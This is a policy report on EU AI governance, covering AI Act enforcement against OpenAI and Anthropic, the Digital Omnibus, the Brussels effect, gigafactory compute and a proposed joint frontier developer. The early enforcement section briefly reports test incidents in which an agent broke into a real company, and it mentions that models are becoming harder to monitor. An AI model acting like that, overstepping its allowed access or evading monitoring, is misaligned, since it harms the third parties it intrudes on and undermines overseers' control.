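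OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

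The Commission may lose the legal argument. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers told Euronews that the cases fall outside it. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release or use. The exemption also does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent breaks into a real company. If the exemption applies anyway, the EU will be able to regulate a model's release but not the period before it, when the developer knows least about what the model will do.

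Staffing is another limit. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, wants the staff to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Future Society and other groups raise a more basic problem in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk. The strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and the EU cannot yet check claims such as how much compute a model used.

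### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed one part of the AI Act while it was preparing to enforce another. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delays the rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from August 2028 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

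The Digital Omnibus left the duties on developers of general-purpose models almost unchanged. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. That would cover ChatGPT, for instance. The Omnibus also removed a power that might have mattered, the Commission's ability to make a code of practice valid for the whole industry, including companies that had refused to sign.

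European companies that build or use high-risk systems therefore got more time, while the mostly American companies that build the largest models got none. This makes sense if the largest models carry the largest risks. But it also makes the AI Act look more like a law aimed at American companies than it did in 2024, which is awkward because the US government already makes that complaint.

### Bradford's five conditions

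Rules for the European market could influence AI elsewhere through the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012 and set out five conditions for the effect, which she developed in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*.

The bloc's market must be large enough that companies would rather comply with its rules than leave. The EU has about 450 million people, who use generative AI about as much as Americans do. However, a developer that is short of computing power, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026, could sell the same capacity to customers elsewhere. Leaving Europe might then cost it less than the revenue it earns there.

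The regulator also needs the capacity to enforce its rules. The AI Office has ample legal powers, but its staff is small and it has not completed a case.

A bloc's rules must be stricter than those of other large markets to influence foreign developers, who otherwise adapt to another market's rules. The EU's rules meet this condition for now. California's frontier law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. As American states legislate, it will become harder to tell which safety practices result from EU rules.

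Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of the rules cannot move out of reach. She contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can leave. European users of AI are consumers in this sense. But the Act also tries to influence model development, which mostly happens in the United States and may fall under the research exemption.

Finally, the product must be *non-divisible*, meaning that making a separate version for Europe would cost a company more than following European rules everywhere. Writers on AI disagree most about this condition, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that AI differs from personal data. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere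 and vary only the accompanying risk assessments and disclosures, because two levels of paperwork are cheap compared with building the model. Christoph says frontier models could be an exception, because the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself, but thinks this would work only if the EU specified those changes early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU's Code of Practice already has effects outside the EU. Its safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it. Because customising a model for each market is expensive, companies that have signed the Code will follow it worldwide.

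Given Christoph's exception, the two are closer than they look, and the answer differs from one measure to the next.

| Measure | Can a developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Documentation and disclosures | Yes, cheaply |
| Filters around the model, monitoring of users | Yes, because they run separately from the model |
| Testing before release | Only by releasing the model later in the EU |
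| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy |

Developers rely heavily on filters, which a company could in principle run in some countries only. Anthropic's remedy for the flaw behind the June suspension, for example, was a new filter. But developers rarely release a model at different times in different markets. GovAI's count implies that the four companies it studied released 89% of their models in the EU without delay, so any testing that European law requires must usually be finished before the American launch as well.

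That still does not prove that European law caused the testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own policies on dangerous capabilities by mid-2024, a year before the Code was ready, and the Code drew on them. The Code's main effect on these companies is probably to make such policies harder to abandon. That is useful, but it is a smaller effect than the one Bradford describes, in which companies change what they do.

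### An early forecast and what other countries enacted

Siegmann and Anderljung published the most thorough forecast in 2022, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished a *de facto* effect on companies' products from a *de jure* effect on other governments' laws, and tentatively expected both for parts of the AI Act. They thought the *de facto* effect was especially likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

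Nobody can check that last prediction yet, because the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. The delay makes the prediction less likely to come true, since companies have little reason to redesign products around rules that the EU keeps postponing. The prediction also does not bear very directly on frontier models, because Siegmann and Anderljung worked mainly from the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no separate duties for general-purpose models.

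The de jure effect is easier to check. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, the UK, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents. They coded each provision under four headings: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Experts on each country then checked the findings.

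Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions under at least three headings, but only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya have provisions under all four headings, none of them in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Three-quarters of the binding laws don't define general-purpose AI, which often leaves their scope vague.

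South Korea has come closest to the EU's approach. Its 2025 framework act requires AI companies, including model developers, to assess and manage risks. Like the EU's AI Act, it can cover a model because of its capability or because officials designate it. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require developers to assess risks, but none had passed by the end of July. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April.

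Most governments have regulated the organizations they already supervised, such as banks, online platforms and public bodies that use AI. Their prohibitions cover how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do, so authorities usually can't act until somebody causes harm.

The comparison somewhat favours the EU, because Schwab and colleagues based their headings partly on the AI Act. They also examined texts, not practice, and left out defence. Their finding on evaluation duties should still hold, since a country either has such a duty in law or does not. It means that other governments have so far copied the EU's vocabulary more than its obligations. If the Commission enforces its evaluation duty against a large developer, no other middle power will be enforcing a similar one alongside it.

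### Delayed products and compliance costs

Companies often blame European regulation when they release a product late in the EU or not at all. The best-known cases concerned laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the US and UK | Privacy |
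| Meta's AI assistant | Postponed in June 2024; arrived in March 2025 with fewer features | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licence terms excluded EU companies from 2024 | Mainly privacy, over training data |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025, five months after the US | Competition, according to Apple |

All of these cases began before August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Fear of the coming law may have contributed, and companies have an interest in blaming rules they dislike. But anyone who wants to prevent such delays should look first at privacy and competition law.

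GovAI's comparison with Britain supports this. The EU's rate of delayed or withheld releases was only four percentage points above Britain's, a difference of roughly 15 releases. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so privacy law may explain some of the British delays too. Rules specific to the EU, of which the AI Act is only one, have added at most about four points. The gap could still grow, because the count ended in May 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act.

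The cost to local companies depends on which part of the Act applies to them. Few European companies build general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a business that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a "provider" only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Most European AI companies use far less. They are customers of the large developers, and the Act entitles them to documentation and a channel for complaints. That may be why the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe's response to the Hugging Face incident as "silence" rather than complaining about red tape.

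The high-risk rules are a heavier burden. A 2021 study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A large manufacturer already has such a system, but a start-up with ten employees probably doesn't. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by between 12 and 16 months but didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models.

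### American retaliation

The Trump administration objects to European digital regulation in general, and its threats have become more specific. In August 2025 the president threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. That December the US Trade Representative named European companies that Washington might penalise in retaliation, including SAP, Siemens and Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital legislation, from entering the United States. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026, Soares reports, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

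The Google fine came under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Breton's visa ban concerned the rules on online content. The AI Act has not yet led to a fine, so nobody knows how Washington would respond to one. The threats have not stopped the EU from enforcing its other digital laws. But the visa ban shows that the administration acts on some of its threats, and the one about chips is serious for a bloc that wants to build data centres.

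The US may react more mildly to a safety case. Hugging Face is an American company, and some members of Congress want developers to build in a way to shut their models down. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and Brussels hopes this will help its case for global rules, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. None of this binds the president, who controls tariffs and export licences. The Commission would have a stronger case if it concerned a break-in at a European company rather than missing paperwork.

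### The argument that regulation has become counterproductive

Leicht thinks that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers through domestic law and instead regulate how people use AI. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his reasoning, the EU has repeatedly delayed the AI Act, and enforcement against the leading companies is politically fragile. International agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Earlier European technology laws spread when few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer the case. Countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption that AI causes and receive few of the gains. In his view, domestic laws aimed at frontier developers never had more than a marginal effect on frontier development and now do harm.

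He is right about the political attention, and the mapping supports his claim that few governments have followed the EU. His point about delay fits the high-risk rules much better than the rules for developers, whose enforcement began on the date the Act set. Whether it is fragile is still unclear.

Schwab and colleagues answer that rules on use cannot replace rules on development. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children, or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, depends on its training data and safety training, and every product built on it inherits the result. A hospital or school that buys the product cannot change this. Leicht could reply that the EU cannot change it either if the developer and its government refuse. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether the EU has the power to influence how foreign developers build models. Seven large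 developers accepted the safety chapter, which is some evidence that it has a little.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), written for a Brussels think tank with support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, accepts part of Leicht's criticism. It recommends that the EU work with other middle powers to regulate moderately and use competition law to keep a few companies from dominating AI. This approach would address dependence as well as safety, but competition cases have angered Washington most so far.

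Supporters of strict enforcement think that hesitating would be the worse mistake. Touzet expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Researchers and civil-society groups argue, in a letter that SaferAI helped organise, that the regime will lose credibility if the Commission never uses its penalties. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 29 European specialists in 2024, before the enforcement powers existed. They broadly agreed that the success of AI regulation would depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical details.

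The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic should test these positions. If the Commission opened proceedings and then dropped them under American pressure, Leicht's view would look much stronger, and developers would know they could ignore the next request. If it got the two companies to substantially change how they contain models during testing, countries well beyond Europe would benefit, because the companies would hardly run safer tests for only one market.

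## Building domestic computing capacity

A bloc needs computers it can keep using without a foreign supplier's consent, because regulation cannot keep a service running after the supplier withdraws it. The EU is trying to get them through its gigafactory programme, in which private companies build large AI data centres and public authorities promise to buy part of the capacity. Bidding for the largest sites closed on 3 December 2026, and the EU will choose winners in 2027. Most of the public money depends on the EU budget after 2027.

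### The gigafactory programme

The EU already has 19 *AI factories*, supercomputing centres whose staff help researchers and small companies use AI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys and runs shared supercomputers, oversees them. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), the factories represent an investment of €2.6 billion. Their most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100 chips.

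In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. The plan set aside €20 billion for four gigafactories with about 100,000 latest-generation chips each. A non-binding call that spring drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, worth more than €230 billion in total (Renewable Energy Industry, *EU launches multi-billion euro tender for AI gigafactories*, 2026). Regulation 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026, allowed EuroHPC JU to support such sites. EuroHPC JU opened the formal call on 30 July, now for up to seven gigafactories. The Commission hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract €20 billion from private investors.

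The gigafactories have become smaller as their number has grown. In 2025, EuroHPC JU described gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced processors. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets lower minimums for most sites and measures them in equivalents of the H100, a 2022 chip. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so roughly 44,000 B200s would meet even the highest minimum.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
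|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size at opening (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money at opening, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Possible host countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
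| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The list of host countries comes from Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* (2026). Eight more countries are helping to fund the medium sites.

The minimums total 220,000 H100-equivalents at opening and 600,000 after expansion. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. That is true of compute in the public AI factories, but if the EU as a whole already has about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, as the AI Competitiveness Tracker implies, the completed sites would add a little over 40%. They would equal about 3% of current US capacity. Bidders may build more than the minimum, but the EU will not pay more if they do.

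National governments must at least match whatever the EU pays. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget and the other €4 billion depends on the next budget. With the matching national money, about €2 billion of the €10 billion is reasonably firm.

Some member states have been slow to commit their half of the funding. In October, EuroHPC JU moved the tender deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone means little, because companies seldom submit a large tender three weeks early. The second extension is a worse sign. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave the medium sites until February so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit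 their financial commitments, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Some governments had therefore signed up for the programme before securing the money.

Several groups have said they will bid. Spain's consortium includes the telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS and the bank Santander. Portugal wants to build at the port of Sines and has up to €200 million of national money for it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan a site spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. All four countries are on the list for medium sites, so the five firms probably have until February to bid.

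When the call launched, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported that the sites should be operating by mid-2028, which now looks slightly early. EuroHPC JU planned to sign contracts about two months after bidding closed, and winners then have up to 18 months to open their sites. The deadline would therefore be about August 2028 for the large sites and October for the medium ones.

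### From money to a working data centre

A consortium with funding still needs land, electricity, a grid connection, chips, an experienced operator and customers, and a European project can stall at any of these.

Spain's bid for a European AI gigafactory shows how slow even acquiring land can be. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that the consortium was far from meeting the EU's timetable. The Catalan government did not approve the sale of the site, more than 132,000 square metres in Móra la Nova, until mid-November (Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026)), about two weeks before the bid was due. By then, environmental groups and a trade union had formed a campaign to stop the project. They object to its use of water and electricity. Alexandre's *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova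 consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars* (2026) compares its electricity use to that of 180,000 households.

Connecting a site to the grid usually takes longer than building it. Ember, an energy think tank, estimated in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs, such as Frankfurt and Dublin, waited an average of seven to ten years for a connection. The gigafactory tender requires enough power for the first chips within 18 months of signature. A large site would need only 20–50 MW at that stage, but at least 150 MW after expansion. In practice, a consortium can promise to meet the deadline only if it already has a connection or has chosen a place with spare capacity. This helps explain why so many bids come from the edges of the bloc rather than from the cities where most data centres are.

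Electricity in Europe can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). A site drawing 150 MW all year uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours. If an American site pays €60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about €80 million a year, and a European site's would cost €160–240 million. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion to build and run. If the owner writes off €4.5 billion over five years, that adds €900 million a year. On these rough figures, the more expensive electricity would raise the site's annual cost by 8–16%.

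That could drive away customers who care mainly about price. But a delay in connecting to the grid would be worse. If the chips arrived a year before the connection, the owner would waste about €900 million, more than the extra cost of electricity over five years. European governments that want more compute should probably speed up grid connections before subsidising electricity.

Nearly all the chips will be American. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm so that bidders can get the hardware they need. The letters may help bidders get chips sooner, but the manufacturers cannot promise that the US government will license the sales.

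Few European companies have run anything as large as an AI gigafactory. In June, EuroHPC JU planned to accept consortia that had recently built and operated one AI facility of at least 5 MW. A completed gigafactory would be at least 24 times that size. The low requirement is understandable, because a stricter one would have favoured the American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less, but it increases the risk of delays and faults.

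A data centre also needs customers from the day it opens, because its chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. *Bernhard, in Ausverkauft*, reports that Deutsche Telekom has sold all the capacity of its AI data centre in Munich and is doubling the number of chips there, which will bring the site to 20 MW and cost just under €250 million. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, has nevertheless set conditions for taking part in a gigafactory because he thinks the tender provides for too little use of the machines. These positions are consistent, because Telekom has found buyers for a small site and a gigafactory would need roughly seven times as many buyers.

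### What a gigafactory could train and run

A popular way to judge a data centre is to ask whether it could train a frontier model. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 2.25×10^15 operations a second. A training run uses perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

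100,000 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 7×10^26 FLOP.

This example uses Nvidia's figure for the B200's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The EU's tender sets its minimum in H100s, which are slower, so a site that only meets that minimum would have much less computing power.

| Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, at opening | 25,000 | 0.8×10^26 |
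| Large, at opening | 40,000 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Medium, after expansion | 75,000 | 2.3×10^26 |
| Large, after expansion | 100,000 | 3.1×10^26 |
| 100,000 B200 chips | about 227,000 | 7×10^26 |

Even the smallest of these runs would exceed the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but frontier runs are much larger. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, but if the largest runs have tripled every year since, they are now above 2×10^27 FLOP. In 90 days, the 100,000 B200s could do about a third of that, and a completed large gigafactory about an eighth. If that growth continues, the gigafactory's share would fall to between 1% and 2% by early 2029, about when the expansion might finish.

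A developer could improve on this by training for longer, or by using 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed. It could also combine several sites, though chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and long distances slow that exchange. None of these measures closes a gap of ten times or more. The calculation also assumes one developer gets the whole site for three months, but for very large jobs, such as training a foundation model, the tender obliges operators only to make their best efforts to provide the machines in one block.

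The final training run is also a small part of the compute a developer needs. Researchers first test designs on smaller models, generate training data and abandon runs that go wrong. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which less than $1 billion went to the final training runs of the models it released. About $2 billion went to running models for users, and most of the rest to experiments. A European developer with enough compute for one frontier run would therefore still lack the compute to work out what to train. A joint frontier project would need several times the figures above.

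For a bloc that mainly wants continuity of supply, running models matters more than training them. A model produces text in *tokens*, or fragments of words, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2×10^11 operations per token. Chips are less efficient at running models than at training them. If they reach 10% of their top speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could produce about 50 million tokens a second.

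That comes to nearly 10,000 tokens, or several thousand words, a day for each of the EU's 450 million people. One completed gigafactory could keep a chatbot available to everyone in the EU during a cut-off if it had an open-weight or European model to run. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need far more tokens. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second nonstop uses as many as hundreds of people chatting, and the same site could run only about a million such agents. If most of the EU's roughly 200 million workers come to rely on agents, even seven gigafactories will meet only a small part of the demand.

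These numbers are rough, and more efficient models would make them more favourable. But they suggest Europe can get useful insurance from far less compute than it would need to compete at the frontier.

### How much control a bloc gets

Control over a data centre depends on where it is, who owns it, which country's law binds the operator, who supplies the software that manages the machines, and who makes the chips. Location gives the least control, though politicians tend to call a data centre sovereign because it is in Europe. Each row of the table below adds one European element to those above it.

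| What is European | What this protects against | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Loss of access to sites abroad | Washington orders the American operator to drop European users |
| Ownership of the site | An American owner closing or selling it | An American tenant still runs the machines under US law |
| Operator | Orders and warrants addressed to American cloud companies | A foreign supplier withdraws the management software |
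| Software | Loss of licences and updates | The operator cannot buy new or replacement chips |
| Chips | A block on American chip exports | Shortages of foreign materials or factory equipment |

Relying on a closed American model is a separate problem because its developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do in June, even if everything else in the data centre is European.

Under the tender, a gigafactory must be in an EU country. Its lead company must be under European control, and staff of that company or of the host organisation must carry out critical operations within the EU. These rules would protect users from most orders to American cloud companies, and from American warrants. The software need not be European-controlled when a site opens, but EuroHPC JU wants a European-controlled stack in use within four years of opening, which could mean 2032. It only encourages bidders to consider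 European chip designs. No European company makes a chip that competes with Nvidia's for training large models, so a stricter rule would have left the sites without competitive chips.

Export controls could therefore still stop a gigafactory from growing. The June slides also include a contract term that would require operators that buy American processors to take all appropriate measures to comply with any US restrictions on how the gigafactory uses them. EuroHPC JU described the terms as preliminary. If the signed contracts include this one, Washington could restrict how Europeans use chips they already have, and operators that refused to comply would breach their European contract. This would be hard to reconcile with the tender's aim of protecting the sites from foreign law.

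The term stems from the 2025 trade deal with the United States, in which the EU agreed to follow American security requirements for AI chips. The United States mainly worries that chips or access to them will reach China, so most restrictions would probably be tolerable. The European governments that sign the contracts should still ask for a limit on what future restrictions can cover.

### Public purchases as guaranteed demand

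Regulation 2026/150 allowed public authorities to support a gigafactory by paying part of the cost of the computers or by promising to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU chose to buy time. Payments begin when a site opens and run for five years, so taxpayers lose little if a consortium fails to build. The consortium has to raise all the money first, but it can show its lenders a signed contract with a customer that is unlikely to go bankrupt.

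The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. With the national share, public purchases will normally come to about a third of that spending. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks this makes the gigafactories look more like a subsidy to private companies than like the EU's earlier public supercomputers.

The cap also makes the headline figure of €10 billion less likely. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment. EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Unless the large sites cost much more than that, they will not qualify for the full amount.

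When a large site opens, the EU and national governments would together pay it about €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. In return, they would get finished services as well as access to the machines. Initially, 60% of the purchase would be for platforms on which developers build and train models, and 40% for ready-made AI services that a ministry or small company can use without experts. This seems sensible for public administrations, many of which could do little with chips alone.

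The operator must find other customers for the rest of the capacity. The tender lets bidders count global cloud companies as *anchor customers*, large tenants whose long contracts make a site profitable. These tenants may run their part of the site themselves and are exempt from most of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future, a think tank that works on digital policy, objects that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory are largely the ones whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce.

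KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, anticipated this problem in a March 2026 letter asking EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which non-European cloud companies held a dominant position. The rule on European control of the lead company partly meets this request, but it does not stop an American company from renting most of the machines.

Open Future also questions whether European companies and researchers will want computing on this scale, as the whole programme assumes. If they need smaller, specialised models instead, the EU will have paid for the wrong infrastructure and pushed its own AI industry towards large models. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) had already distinguished gigafactories built around a few customers with very high demand from those shared by many customers with low or moderate demand. The tender is meant to start with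 the first kind and move towards the second, so bidders are asked for a plan to widen their customer base over time.

American tenants bring Europe some benefits. They pay for buildings and grid connections that Europeans could use later, and Barczentewicz and Shamir hope their presence will give Washington a reason for restraint. But a European hospital cannot use rented-out machines during a cut-off unless somebody has the right to take them back. The tender gives a public oversight body a say over sensitive foreign customers, and screening rules cover the tenants' own users. A right for public authorities to reclaim capacity in an emergency would address Open Future's concern more directly, though tenants would pay less for space they might lose.

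### The Cloud and AI Development Act and public procurement

To address weak demand, the Commission proposed a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June 2026. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet adopted it. The law is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

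Tripling in that time means growth of 17–25% a year. Other regions are building too, so this would not triple Europe's share of world compute, the outcome imagined in the Europe 2031 scenario. It might not reduce dependence either. The Commission's impact assessment, cited by Open Future, finds that data-centre operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner. If the law only made building easier, American companies would probably take much of the new capacity.

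The part of the law on public buyers may therefore matter more. Public authorities in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. The firm public money for the gigafactories, about €2 billion over five years, is 0.02% of what authorities spend in that time. Most of their spending is unrelated to computing, but if they committed 1% of the total to European cloud and AI services, that would be €20 billion every year. The Commission hopes the gigafactories will attract the same amount of private investment, but only once.

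A binding commitment to buy matters greatly to a company deciding whether to build, because a bank will lend against a signed contract, and perhaps against a legal duty to buy, but not against a strategy paper that encourages ministries to consider European suppliers. Under the proposal, authorities that classed a service at the highest security level would effectively have to choose a provider that is not American-owned. The resulting demand depends on how many services they class at that level, and a ministry that is happy with its American provider has a reason to choose a lower one.

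A duty to buy European would also have drawbacks. Public bodies would sometimes pay more for a weaker service, and the loss would be greatest where the best models matter most, as Barczentewicz argues about defence. European suppliers with guaranteed customers would have less reason to improve. The US government would probably treat the rule as discrimination and might respond with tariffs or limits on exports of the chips that the gigafactories need.

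Governments could reduce these costs by limiting the duty to essential services. Tax offices, hospitals and emergency services most need to keep working during a cut-off, and much of what they do with AI does not require the best model. Requiring them to be able to run essential services on European-operated machines would give operators steady demand and leave authorities free to use American models for everything else.

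Companies bidding for the large gigafactories had to submit their prices by 3 December, before the law had passed and before anyone knew how much the next EU budget would provide, so they could not count on either.

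## Building a model of one's own: a joint frontier project or a fast follower

European data centres could keep AI running during a cut-off only if they had a model to run. Europe can use foreign open weights for as long as foreign developers publish them, or it could build its own model. Matching the American leaders would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but staying some months behind them as a fast follower has so far cost far less.

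### Leicht's design for a frontier developer

Leicht published his plan in June 2026, days after Washington shut off Fable 5. He says readers can take it either as a plan or as proof that it would never work, and he expects governments not to carry it out.

The founding members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. The UK, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation to join, and the project would offer cooperation to smaller partners such as Norway and Switzerland. Other countries could pay for access to the models but would have no vote. Members would make most of their contributions, in money and other resources, irrevocably at the start, because Washington would try to tempt them away one at a time.

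The developer would be structured like a private company and run by a small group of exceptional researchers, since no other kind of organisation is known to produce frontier models. Governments would pay most of the early costs and own the result. The company would absorb teams from Mistral, Canada's Cohere and others, but not keep their management or brands, because Leicht thinks the best researchers believe those companies have already failed.

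Each member government would appoint a "czar" of ministerial rank, with a team of specialists. The czars would explain the project to their governments and warn the project when it was close to doing something a government could not accept. They would have no part in the technical work.

The company would use proven training methods and leave the search for new ones to others. It would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips, such as the B200, and 5–6 GW of power. Until its own data centres opened, it would rent machines and take over public supercomputers from the academics who use them now. Leicht expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. If things went well, a frontier model might follow about two years after launch.

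The project would also need American AI agents at the start, because agents already do much of the coding in leading labs. Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for building competing ones, and other labs may do the same. Until the project had a good coding model of its own, it would depend on American goodwill for coding agents as well as chips.

### What the $500 billion covers

| Item | $ billion | Basis for the figure |
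|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | The planned construction of one large American lab |
| Staff | 65 | Reported pay at Meta, for about 3,150 people |
| Buying existing companies | 25 | About half the sector, near current valuations |
| Temporary computing | 25 | Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month for one cluster |
| Energy | 13 | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for grids and power plants |
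| Foreign AI agents | 3 | A guess at 18 months' use |
| Political costs | 80 | A comparison with spending on Covid and energy crises |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Leicht calls the total a rough approximation, and each part is partly a guess. The compute figure matters most because it is more than half of the total. Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and his numbers could be off by a lot, but his compute figure looks reasonable. It works out to $92,000–100,000 per chip, including buildings, while a gigafactory that cost €4–5 billion and held the minimum of about 44,000 B200s would work out to $104,000–130,000 per chip.

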